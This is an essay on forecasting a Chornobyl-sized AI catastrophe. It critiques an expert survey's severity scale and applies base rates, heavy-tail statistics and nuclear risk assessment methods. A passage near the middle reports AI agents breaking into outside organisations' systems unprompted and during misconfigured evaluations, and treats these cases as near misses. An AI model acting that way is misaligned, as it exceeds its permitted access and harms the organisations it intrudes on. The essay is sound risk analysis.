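The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts received histograms of the panel's answers, the other participants' anonymous comments, and summaries of those comments. An AI wrote at least some of the summaries. The form already contained the experts' previous answers, which they could leave unchanged. The supplement includes samples of feedback on who is vulnerable from the second and third rounds, but samples of feedback on severity only from the third. Experts may therefore have had only one chance to revise the severity probabilities that made the headlines.

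Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) finished all three rounds. The published probabilities are final averages and don't show how much the experts changed their estimates between rounds, though the raw data are public, so somebody could check. The written comments offer only partial evidence. One expert changed their scores for competition between AI developers after reading others' arguments that it underlies quite severe harms. Another kept their original estimates for overreliance on AI and wondered whether people were just subtracting a round 5 or 10 points for the mitigations. Without measuring the changes, it is hard to tell how much of any agreement came from good arguments and how much from experts moving toward the average.

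### The leading risks

The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity. "Dangerous capabilities" means AI abilities such as deception, hacking or weapons design, which could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to attack others.

| Risk | Experts in this area | Chance of catastrophe in five years, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
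|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | between 5% and 10% |

These five risks rank highest by average severity, not by probability of catastrophe, although Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* presents them as the most likely to turn catastrophic. Under business as usual, the panel put the probability of catastrophe at about 17% for AI misalignment and about 14% for governance failure, both higher than its figure for false information. False information makes the list because average severity also depends on the middle levels of harm.

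With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 risks stayed at 5% or more.

The intervals come from bootstrapping, which draws many random samples from the experts' answers and recalculates the average each time. They indicate how much the average might shift with a different group of similar experts, not whether such experts are right. The interval for false information extends below 10%, so the count of 18 could easily have been a few higher or lower. Saeri and colleagues treat 10% as a reference level for comparing risks and warn that small changes to the scale could move some risks across it.

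The 5% floor is harder to trust. Even toxic content and the welfare of AI systems reach it, although the scale didn't include harm to AI systems. One expert was more than 99.999% sure that AI welfare, as the survey described it, was not a risk. People who have to split 100 points among five boxes tend to put a few in every box, and that habit alone could produce much of a 5% estimate, though less of a 21.5% one.

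### Where Chornobyl falls on the scale

The experts worked from a table that described each level of harm in ten areas. Two of them bear directly on a Chornobyl-sized catastrophe.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | none, or minor injuries | under $10,000 |
| 2, minor | moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
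| 4, severe | mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5, catastrophic | over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

The Chornobyl accident is catastrophic by cost but severe at most by deaths. The thirty early deaths alone would put it at level 3. It reaches level 4 if "casualties" includes the patients with radiation sickness or if later cancers are counted. Even the highest projected death toll is far below level 5.

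So the published probabilities of catastrophe leave out most disasters with a death toll like Chornobyl's. An AI failure that killed eighty people would be level 3, and one that killed eight thousand would be level 4, the same level as a war that killed 900,000. Adding up the probabilities for levels 3 to 5 wouldn't fix this, because level 3 also includes much smaller events, starting at a single casualty or a loss of $1 million.

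This may be why the study's leading risks differ so much from LEAP's. LEAP's forecasters most often expected a first disaster to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. The closest Delphi category, lack of capability or robustness, isn't among the five most severe. An AI error in a power grid or water system can kill fifty people much more easily than a million.

The financial scale also has a gap, because losses between $10 billion and $100 billion belong to no level. The scale for property damage has the same gap. Catastrophic losses originally began at $10 billion, but the organisers raised the minimum to $100 billion during pilot testing because estimates of current damage, for example from cybercrime, already exceeded the lower figure. They decided against adding a sixth level because it would make the survey too taxing. One participant asked which level to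 choose for a loss inside the gap. Anyone who expected a loss of $50 billion had to round up or down, and rounding up would inflate the probability of a catastrophe, the result the study became known for.

Level 5 equates $100 billion with a million deaths, or $100,000 per death, compared with $2 billion per death for LEAP. Unlike LEAP's event, the Delphi study's catastrophe is therefore much easier to reach through financial losses than through deaths. The 21.5% chance that dangerous capabilities cause a catastrophe is probably better understood as a chance of enormous financial losses than of a million deaths. Axios instead reported a one-in-five chance of harm that "could kill millions". The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) is more careful and presents deaths, financial losses and the collapse of democracy as alternatives.

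Some of the other descriptions of level 5 are far worse than a $100 billion loss, and some are arguably milder. Global democratic collapse and "authoritarian lock-in" count as catastrophic, and Saeri and colleagues concede that lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The example for infrastructure is several countries without power, which happened on 28 April 2025 when a failure that didn't involve AI blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal for much of a day. Spain's main employers' federation put the cost there at about €1.6 billion. An expert who took the descriptions literally could have rated a repeat as catastrophic for infrastructure but only severe for financial loss. The survey collected a single distribution for all ten areas together, so readers can't tell from the published average which area an expert had in mind.

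### What the 24 figures imply together

Combining the risks into one chance of an AI catastrophe requires an assumption about how they are related. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of turning catastrophic within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%.

But the risks are not independent. Some overlap by definition. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon could fall under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Other entries are causes of harm rather than kinds of harm. Peter Slattery, one of the organisers, told MIT's Sloan business school that competitive dynamics is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". A company might rush out a badly tested model that regulators fail to stop and criminals use to wreck a payment system. Experts could reasonably count that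 one disaster under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks.

The experts' answers imply a total chance of catastrophe of at least 21.5%, the figure for dangerous capabilities and the largest for any category, provided the 120 specialists who rated that category are representative of the whole panel. The total would be exactly 21.5% if every catastrophe fell under dangerous capabilities, whatever other categories it also belonged to. The university's statement that the experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe from AI is therefore correct, but their answers imply a higher minimum.

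The risks could also be distinct but share a cause. In an invented example, there is a one-in-five chance that AI advances so fast that each of the 18 risks has a 40% chance of turning catastrophic, and otherwise each has a 2.5% chance. Each risk still averages 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 10%. If the risks are independent at a given pace of progress, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 0.2 × (1 − 0.6^18) + 0.8 × (1 − 0.975^18), or about 49%. The same 18 figures are therefore compatible with totals of 21.5%, 49% and 85%. If the risks tended to exclude one another, the total could be above 85%.

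The experts did not estimate this total. The organisers expect catastrophic outcomes to be correlated, and MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) says the separate figures should not be combined.

### Losses that accumulate

The severity scale doesn't require a catastrophe to be a single event like Chornobyl, and some participants clearly added up years of smaller losses. One wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already far exceed the catastrophic level of "$20b per year", and another comment applies the same figure to financial scams. That annual figure isn't in the scale and appears to be $100 billion divided by five years. On this reading, if AI were to blame for all of the nearly $21 billion that Americans reported losing to cyber-enabled crime in 2025, the same losses each year would add up to a catastrophe by 2030.

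Unemployment can also reach the threshold without a dramatic event. One expert noted that if a million software engineers who earned $100,000 each spent a year out of work, the loss would be $100 billion and so "catastrophic", even in a future that was going well for most people. Another asked whether to count all the harm an AI system does or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. Their example was a statistical estimate of kidney function that causes some patients to miss out on transplants, when the alternative might be a blood test that their insurance wouldn't cover. Without an agreed answer, two experts who expect the same events could give very different probabilities.

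The published figures are means, so a few people reading the question in this way could have a large effect on them. If 10 of the 84 experts on weapons and cyberattacks had thought the threshold had practically been crossed and said 90%, while the other 74 said 12%, the mean would be about 21%, almost exactly the published figure, and the median would be 12%. The comments don't show how many experts did this. The organisers chose excerpts partly to reflect views that several people shared, but they removed all identifiers, so one participant may have written several of them.

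Accumulated losses also make any conversion to a yearly rate less meaningful. A 21.5% chance of at least one event in five years corresponds to a rate of about 0.05 a year, or one event in roughly 21 years. A yearly rate suits separate events such as explosions or blackouts, but not fraud losses that build up steadily and either pass $100 billion by 2030 or fall short.

### Whether the panel was too worried

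The organisers give several reasons why the estimates might be too high. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry more than their colleagues. Each expert rated only their own specialities, where their concern may be greatest. Specialists also tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do.

The survey also invited all the experts, whatever their speciality, to choose their top three concerns from the full list, which offers a partial check on the specialists' answers. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralisation at 23.5%. Dangerous capabilities tied for fourth at 21.6%. All three were among the specialists' leading risks, and the wider panel chose them more often than the 12.5% expected if everyone had picked at random. But overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the concerns and only twentieth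 by severity. A ranking also can't show whether the whole panel's probabilities are too high.

The experts disagreed most about the worst outcomes. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe, almost three times the panel's average. Saeri and colleagues say that the experts disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities, than about risks like cybercrime. The estimate at the top of their table is therefore among those with the least evidence.

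The study gives no separate probability for disasters much larger than its catastrophic threshold. It cites forecasting tournaments that put the chance of 800 million deaths by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but rightly treats this as a different question. It finds more support in the Metaculus question about 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage, and says the panel's judgements broadly match platform forecasts to within an order of magnitude. But a disaster could satisfy the Metaculus question with a thousandth of the deaths that level 5 requires, and an estimate of 21.5% is within an order of magnitude of any probability from about 2% to 100%.

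## Estimating from past accidents

Insurers usually estimate how likely a flood or a car crash is by counting past ones and assuming that the future will be roughly like the past, rather than by asking a panel. The base rate, which is how often events of a kind have happened, is a natural place to start with AI too. But no accident firmly traced to AI has been as large as Chornobyl, so the base rate is zero over any number of years, and hardly anyone believes that the danger is zero.

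### A rate from a count of zero

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way around this in the eighteenth century. If an event has happened in s of n trials, his rule gives (s + 1)/(n + 2) as the chance that it happens in the next trial. The rule follows from treating every chance between 0 and 100% as equally plausible at first, then updating on what happens.

If we treat each year as a trial and start from OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022, we have nearly four years without a Chornobyl-sized catastrophe, so the chance of one in the next year is (0 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 17%. If we start instead from 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College introduced the name "artificial intelligence", we have 70 years without one, and the chance falls to 1/72, or 1.4%.

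A shortcut called the rule of three estimates how high the yearly chance of an event could be before a run of years without one became surprising. If the yearly chance is p, the chance of n years without an event is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives a p of about 3/n. Seventy years without an event therefore make a yearly chance above about 4% hard to believe. Four years without one rule out very little. The shortcut is crude for so few years and gives a limit of 75%, while the exact limit is 53%. Even if the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 50%, four years would pass without one 1 time in 16.

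Under Laplace's assumptions, after n quiet years, the chance that the next m are also quiet is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). For the 24 years to the end of 2050, the chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore 83% if we count from ChatGPT and 25% if we count from 1956. The LEAP experts' 62% for a similar event lies between the two, so it is consistent with the record, but almost any estimate would be.

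The 17% also comes more from Laplace's starting assumption than from anything AI has done. With no trials, his rule gives 1/2, so somebody who applied it on the day ChatGPT came out would have reached the strange conclusion that a Chornobyl-sized catastrophe within a year was as likely as not. Four years without one lower that estimate to 17%. Statisticians often prefer a starting assumption that puts more weight on chances near 0 and 100%, which changes the formula to (s + 0.5)/(n + 1) and lowers the two estimates for next year to 10% and 0.7%.

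### Choosing the reference class

Changing the formula roughly halves the estimates, but changing the start date alters them by a factor of twelve. The start date determines the reference class, the set of past cases from which we take the base rate. For most of the years since 1956, AI meant programs that played draughts or proved theorems in a laboratory, which were very unlikely to kill anyone. The years since 2022 resemble the future much more closely, but there are only four of them.

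A calendar year is also an odd unit for a technology whose use is growing so fast. Nuclear engineers count reactor-years, so a year with 400 reactors running counts for 400 times as much as a year with one. Suppose, for illustration, that the use of AI in places where it could do serious harm has doubled every year. If the first year after ChatGPT counts as one unit, the four years so far add up to 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units, and the coming year will add 16. The chance that those 16 units pass without a catastrophe is (15 + 1)/(15 + 16 + 1), or one half, so the same clean record now gives even odds of a catastrophe within a year.

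We could also count technologies instead of years. Steam boilers, railways, dams, chemical plants, airliners and nuclear reactors have all had accidents that killed dozens of people or more. Laplace's rule then gives a probability of (6 + 1)/(6 + 2), or 88%, that the next technology will have one too, but it doesn't estimate when. However, this list is easy to write because the accidents were famous. A list of telephones, photocopiers and pocket calculators, with no such accidents, would give (0 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 20%.

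*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, by Zach Freitas-Groff, collects dozens of reference classes for a disaster far larger than Chornobyl, human extinction caused by superhuman AI by 2070. The resulting estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. One class consists of earlier inventions that once seemed threatening, none of which has ended humanity. It gives a probability between 0.6% and 6% over fifty years, depending largely on which inventions he counts. The high estimates rely on the record of a newly intelligent species, humans, whose arrival was followed by the extinction of about half of the species of very large animals.

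Critics call this "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep responding with a new reference class. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that it is useful to see which ones a high or low estimate depends on. For a Chornobyl-sized catastrophe, an estimate below 2% a year requires counting the decades when AI was mostly harmless. An estimate of 17% or more requires either using a very short record or assuming that risk grows with use.

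### Whether the count is really zero

All of these calculations assume that there have been no AI catastrophes so far, which is disputable. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, includes the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down because it relied on a single faulty sensor. The software followed fixed rules and didn't learn from data, so most engineers wouldn't call it AI. But much of what researchers called AI in the decades after 1956 also followed fixed rules. Anyone who counts those decades as years of AI without a catastrophe can't easily leave out the crashes. Counting 2018 and 2019 as catastrophe years gives two in 70, which triples the estimate for next year to 3/72, or 4.2%.

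To say that AI caused a disaster, an investigator has to show that an AI system was involved, that the harm would have been absent or much smaller without it, and that its role was large compared with that of the people involved. Incident databases usually have a looser standard. The OECD counts an event as an AI incident if an AI system led to harm "directly or indirectly". These databases rely heavily on news reports, so they include many events in which AI played a minor part and miss harm that nobody noticed or made public. Few countries give anyone powers over AI comparable to those of air-crash investigators, who can seize the wreckage and the flight recorders.

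The strike on the Iranian elementary school killed enough people to qualify, but the American military has refused to say whether AI played a part, as Futurism reported. Counting the strike as an AI catastrophe would double the estimate for the period since ChatGPT's release, from 1/6 to 2/6. If we assume a 10% chance that AI was a main cause, the weighted average of the two is about 18%, only slightly above 1/6. The 10% is a guess, although some people in the Pentagon presumably know whether AI was a main cause.

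Accidents can be hard to count even when nobody doubts their cause. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives 3 to 5 accidents with damage to a reactor's core in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. The number of accidents depends on whether the three reactors that melted down at Fukushima in 2011 count as one accident or three. These ranges put the rate between one accident in 5,000 reactor-years and one in 2,000. Anyone counting AI accidents would have to make a similar choice if one widely used model failed in forty hospitals on the same day.

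### Extrapolating from smaller accidents

When large accidents are too rare to count, statisticians can count smaller ones and extrapolate. Unlike people's heights, which cluster around an average, losses from disasters usually have a heavy tail, meaning that very large events are rare but make up much of the total harm. The Pareto distribution is the simplest description of such a tail. Among events of at least size u, the share that reach a larger size x is (u/x)^α, where a higher exponent α means that large events become rare more quickly.

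The share of accidents costing at least $1 billion that reach $100 billion depends on the exponent α. It is 1 in 10,000 if α = 2, 1 in 100 if α = 1, and about 1 in 13 if α = 0.55. A modest error in α can therefore greatly change the forecast. The exponent is hardest to measure when there are few large events, which is also when it is needed.

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used this approach to ask whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an outlier. Their database held 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. The attack on New York killed 2,749 people by the count they used, and the next largest killed about 500. They removed the New York attack and drew thousands of random samples from the rest. In each sample, they fitted a curve to the attacks that had killed at least ten people. They used each curve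 to estimate the chance that at least one attack would be as deadly as the one they had removed, then averaged the estimates.

Clauset and Woodard's Pareto tail had an exponent of 1.4 in the notation above. (They write it as 2.4 because they describe the density of events at each size, not the share above it.) With that exponent, about one deadly attack in 37,000 would be as large as the one in New York. Among 13,274 attacks, the expected number that large is 0.36, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.36), or 30%. Two other curves fitted the data about as well and gave 19% and 11%. When the computer chose where the tail begins, the Pareto estimate rose to 35%, with a 90% interval from 18% to 67%. Clauset and Woodard therefore give a range of 11% to 35% and conclude that the attack was not a statistical outlier. When they split the attacks by weapon, the estimate rose to 56%.

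Their forecasts for 2012 to 2021 depended even more on how many attacks there would be. With about 400 deadly attacks a year, the three curves gave a 4% to 12% chance of another attack as large. With 2,000 a year they gave 19% to 46%, and with 10,000 they gave 64% to 94%. By the usual counts, no single attack in those years killed as many people. The closest candidate is Islamic State's massacre of Yazidis in August 2014, which killed about 3,000 people by one estimate, but it took place over several days and in many places. One decade is weak evidence about whether 19% or 46% was the better forecast.

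Several statisticians replied in the same journal. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (Cui, Rohe and Zhang, 2013) tested the method on artificial data for which the true chance of a catastrophe was known. The method's 90% intervals contained that value about 90% of the time, as they should, in four of the six set-ups, but only 64% and 71% of the time in the other two. Each test used a thousand data points, so a tail fitted to the few dozen AI accidents with a known death toll would probably be less reliable.

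White (2013) doubted that past rates of human violence tell us much about future ones. Three of the ten American presidents who held office between 1865 and 1901 were assassinated. A forecaster in 1864 would have had no assassinations to go on and expected none, while one in 1902, using the previous forty years, would have expected about five in the twentieth century. Only one more president was assassinated that century. The Secret Service began guarding presidents full-time after William McKinley was killed in 1901, so the assassinations helped to make the rate based on them out of date.

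*Editorial* (Paddock, 2013) notes that other replies questioned the assumption that attacks are independent and come from one unchanging process. Clauset and Woodard themselves say it would be foolish to believe this in a very strong sense. The assumption is even harder to believe for AI, because thousands of systems may run on the same model and share its faults, and the model changes every few months.

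### Nuclear accidents and "dragon kings"

In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) applied similar methods to nuclear power. They compiled 174 accidents since 1946 and estimated the cost of each in dollars, counting every death as $6 million. Accidents costing at least $20 million had become less frequent, and by 2015 the world's roughly 390 operating reactors had about one a year. The costs of accidents since 1980 had a tail exponent of about 0.55, which means a far heavier tail than terrorism's. From this they estimated that an accident at least as costly as Chornobyl would happen about once in 40 years, which gives a 50% chance of one within 27 years. They called the uncertainty "tremendous".

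Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017) published a revised version under the same title in *Risk Analysis*. The preprint gave a 50% chance of another accident on the scale of Fukushima within 50 years. In the published abstract, that period is 60 to 150 years, which is a yearly chance of between 0.5% and 1.2%. The University of Sussex summarised the result by saying that a disaster on the scale of Fukushima or Chornobyl is more likely than not to happen once or twice a century.

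Small differences in the exponent can account for a spread of that size. If there is one accident a year costing more than $20 million, an exponent of 0.5 gives a $100 billion accident about every 70 years, and an exponent of 0.6 gives one about every 165 years. The published abstract gives the exponent only as between 0.5 and 0.6. The cost of the largest accidents was uncertain too. In the preprint, Fukushima made up nearly 60% of the damage. In the published version, Chornobyl and Fukushima together cost almost five times as much as the other 173 accidents combined.

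Some nuclear experts object that every reactor is different and that the industry learns from each accident, so past accidents are no guide to future ones. Wheatley and colleagues answer that drivers and companies learn from accidents too, and insurers still price their risks. Judging by their data, learning can have mixed results. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the median loss fell by a factor of about three and a half, but the tail of the distribution became much heavier. Safety measures seem to have prevented many moderate accidents without preventing the worst ones. The published estimates also leave out any improvements the industry has made since Fukushima, because it was too early to measure their effect.

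The "dragon kings" of the title are events too large to fit the pattern of smaller ones. The four largest releases of radiation, from Chornobyl, Fukushima, Three Mile Island and Kyshtym (a 1957 explosion of nuclear waste in the Soviet Union), form a cluster well above the line that fits the rest. Wheatley and colleagues suggest this is because an accident runs out of control past a certain point, with each failure causing the next. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) also finds such outliers in both radiation and cost. The evidence is stronger for radiation than for cost, but there are too few accidents to settle either question.

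In the terrorism study, small attacks were a fair guide to the largest one, but in the nuclear study, small accidents would have led a forecaster to underestimate the largest. AI accidents could follow either pattern. An AI that gives one hospital bad advice may have little in common with a fault that copies itself from system to system, and forecasters couldn't use a record of accidents like the first to estimate how often to expect the second.

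### Costly cyberattacks

Cyberattacks have a longer record than AI accidents, and companies and governments have estimated the cost of some of them. The costliest was probably NotPetya in June 2017. Russian military hackers hid destructive software in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread to companies around the world, wiping computers at the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The usual estimate of the damage is $10 billion. The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments in the United States, cost its parent company about $3 billion, and the 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy about £1.9 billion.

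In 2025, John Halstead, a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, said in Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* that the base rate of damage from cyberattacks "doesn't seem all that big in the grand scheme of things". NotPetya may have been the worst cyberattack in history, and even very large attacks usually cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A $100 billion attack would be ten times as costly as NotPetya.

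The Pareto formula gives a rough idea of how rare that should be. Suppose there has been one $10 billion attack in the thirty years since the internet became widely used. With an exponent of 1, a $100 billion attack would happen once in 300 years, and with the nuclear exponent of 0.55, about once in 106 years. These figures are very uncertain, because a single event in thirty years is compatible with a true rate from one in five years to one in more than a thousand. Still, on this record a $100 billion cyberattack in any given year looks unlikely.

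AI could raise the rate by making attacks more frequent or more damaging. If attacks of every size became ten times as frequent, the intervals would shrink to 30 years and 11 years. If attacks stayed as rare but each did ten times the damage, an attack like NotPetya would do $100 billion in damage, and such an attack would happen every 30 years, whatever the exponent. Halstead's base rate is a sensible starting point, but the forecast depends on how much AI changes the rate.

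His second reason for thinking that it wouldn't move us far yet was that attacking critical infrastructure requires a lot of independent action in unfamiliar systems, which he called a very high bar for AI. Juraj Jánošík, head of AI at the security company ESET, agreed that a model acting without human direction was far off. The security technologist Bruce Schneier told Transformer that the results of early attempts to have an AI break into a network on its own "aren't great".

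That part of the case is weaker now, because the difficulty of breaking into networks no longer holds AI back. In 2026, AI agents got into the systems of real organisations without anyone asking them to. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during a hacking test. An AI agent reached the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

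The base rate itself holds up better. Nobody has reported deaths from these incidents, or losses anywhere near $100 billion. Breaking into a system is only the first step in an attack like NotPetya, which did its damage because somebody wanted to destroy data and had software that spread by itself. Defenders have AI too, and Schneier expects them to gain more from it in the long run because they can fix the flaws that both sides find, although he called the period in between "kind of scary". The best reason not to rely on the record comes from Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, who pointed out that nobody has a database for entirely new uses of AI. Past losses also come from a time when few people had both the skill for such an attack and the wish to carry it out. If AI supplies the skill, the number of attacks will be limited only by how many people want to carry them out.

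### Near misses

The 2026 incidents can also serve as data. Nuclear regulators have long estimated the risk of meltdowns by studying precursors, events that could have led to an accident if something else had gone wrong. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette, 2021) describes how analysts match a real event to a point in a model of how accidents unfold, then calculate the chance that it would have gone on to damage the reactor's core. Adding up those chances gives the expected number of accidents, which equals the number of precursors multiplied by the average chance that one becomes an accident.

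The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme of this kind since 1979. One of its worst cases came in 2002, when workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold the pressure. The Commission's analysts put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000. Ten such discoveries would together count as 0.06 of an accident, even if none of them led to core damage.

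The method works for reactors because engineers know a good deal about the steps that remain, and have records of how often pumps, valves and diesel generators fail. Based on the American data that Ayoub and colleagues use, a reactor loses its outside power supply about once in 32 years, so 400 reactors would have about 12 such losses a year. Ayoub and colleagues use 1 in 10,000 as a round figure for how often a typical safety system fails. If the backups failed at that rate, loss of outside power would lead to an accident about once in 800 years. Even so, Ayoub and colleagues claim only order-of-magnitude accuracy for their general models.

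The number of AI near misses is uncertain, but we can estimate it roughly. There are three if we count the Hugging Face break-in, the Medicare case and the misconfigured evaluations once each, and more if we count every organisation the agents reached. Companies may have missed or kept quiet about others, so thirty a year is conceivable. The chance that a near miss becomes a Chornobyl-sized catastrophe is harder to estimate, because nobody has measured how often an agent that gets into an outside system goes on to a hospital or a power grid and does serious damage there before anyone can stop it.

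| Chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe | With 3 near misses a year | With 30 near misses a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | one catastrophe in 3 years | three a year |
| 1 in 100 | one in 33 years | one in 3 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | one in 330 years | one in 33 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | one in 3,300 years | one in 330 years |

Disagreement over the count changes the answer by a factor of ten, but reasonable people could disagree about the chance by a factor of a thousand or more. They would be assuming their conclusion when they picked a row. Someone who thinks an agent that strays out of a test is mostly a nuisance will pick the bottom row, while someone who thinks it was luck that the agents ended up at Hugging Face and not in a hospital network will pick one near the top.

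The calculation is more useful in reverse, because it shows what share of near misses would have to end in catastrophe for a forecast to hold. The LEAP experts' forecast of 62% by 2050 corresponds to about 0.04 events a year. If there were three near misses a year and no other kind of AI accident contributed, about 1 in 75 near misses would have to end in catastrophe. For Hinton's "Chernobyl" to be more likely than not by the end of 2027, the share would have to be about 1 in 5.

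A longer record could replace some of the guessing. If 300 agents broke into outside systems and none caused a catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe per break-in would probably be below 1%, by the rule of three. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 break-ins without a catastrophe.

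## Estimating from chains of causes

When engineers first tried to work out how likely a reactor meltdown was, they had no meltdowns to count. Instead, they broke the accident down into smaller failures that do happen, such as a pump that doesn't start or a valve that sticks, and multiplied the chances together. This method, called probabilistic risk assessment, can estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, which any forecast of a Chornobyl-sized AI catastrophe must also do. The nuclear industry has had fifty years to find out how reliable such estimates are.

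### From a poll of experts to the Reactor Safety Study

The earliest estimates of the chance of a serious reactor accident were guesses. In 1957 scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that if a reactor suddenly lost its cooling water and the backup systems also failed, the accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion in damage. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and put the chance at about one in a million per reactor per year. The Commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

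General Electric had already tried to make better estimates. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) describes a 1953 memorandum by the company's chief statistician at the Hanford plutonium reactors, who saw a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes and proposed to estimate the probability of each link separately. But the company's engineers couldn't think of every path to failure, and its statisticians didn't understand reactors. In 1964 its staff conceded that they had failed.

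The fault tree revived the idea. It is a diagram from the missile and aircraft industries that starts with a failure and works backwards to its causes. Causes are joined by AND gates, where all of them must occur for the failure to follow, or by OR gates, where one is enough. Suppose a cooling system has two pumps, each of which fails to start 1 time in 100. If they fail independently, both fail 1 time in 10,000. But both need the same power supply, which fails 1 time in 1,000. The system is lost if both pumps fail OR the supply does, so the chance is about 0.0001 + 0.001, or 1.1 in 1,000. A third pump would hardly reduce the risk, because the power supply accounts for nine-tenths of it.

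An event tree works in the opposite direction, starting with a first failure and splitting at each safeguard according to whether the safeguard works. Analysts take the probabilities for the branches from fault trees and multiply them along each path. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, the cooling system above then fails 1.1 times in 1,000, and the containment building fails 1 time in 10 after that, radiation escapes about once in nine million years.

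Norman Rasmussen of MIT and Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission led about 60 people through three years of such calculations. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, was issued by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had by then taken over as regulator. It put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or an average of one every 200 years in a country with 100 reactors. It put the chance of many deaths far lower, because most melts would release little radiation into places where people lived. The summary claimed that non-nuclear accidents such as fires, dam failures and plane crashes were about 10,000 times more likely than reactors to kill large numbers of people.

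Critics attacked the figures so fiercely that the NRC asked the physicist Harold Lewis to lead an outside review. His group's 1978 report praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and objected to the summary's "soothing tones", according to *The Reactor Safety Study* by the NRC's historian, Thomas Wellock. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty, which the summary gave as a factor of about five in either direction. The NRC disowned the summary in January 1979.

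### The record since 1975

Two months later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, cooling water drained away, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. American reactors had run for a combined total of a little over 400 years, so at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, the chance of a melt by then was about 2%. Yet the accident restored the study's reputation, because Rasmussen's team had named small leaks and operator error as large contributors to the risk when regulators worried mainly about big pipes breaking. The later safeguards also worked, since the containment building kept in almost all the radiation.

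American reactors have now run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years without another core melt. At the study's rate of 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, we would expect 0.25 melts in that time, with a 22% chance of at least one, so a single melt is only weak evidence that the estimate was too low. The worldwide rate given earlier, between one accident in 5,000 reactor-years and one in 2,000, is four to ten times the study's. It includes Chornobyl, whose reactor type Rasmussen's team didn't analyse, but also Fukushima, where the reactors were of much the same American design as one of the two plants the team examined most closely.

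Fukushima also shows that the last link in the chain, the estimate of damage, can be wrong. The worst accident in the study's tables had a one-in-a-billion chance per reactor per year and caused $14 billion in damage, or about $60 billion in 2016 prices. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of compensation, decontamination and waste storage at about $120 billion, excluding the cost of dismantling the plant. Some of the difference reflects how thoroughly Japan chose to clean up, a political decision that fault trees don't include. But in financial terms Fukushima was a catastrophe on the scale of Chornobyl, and the most careful analysis of its day had treated any accident that costly as practically impossible.

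One tsunami had flooded the backup generators of several reactors at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. They had a warning about such failures before the study came out. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that burned through the cables of one reactor's emergency cooling systems. The systems were supposed to be separate, but their cables ran through the same room.

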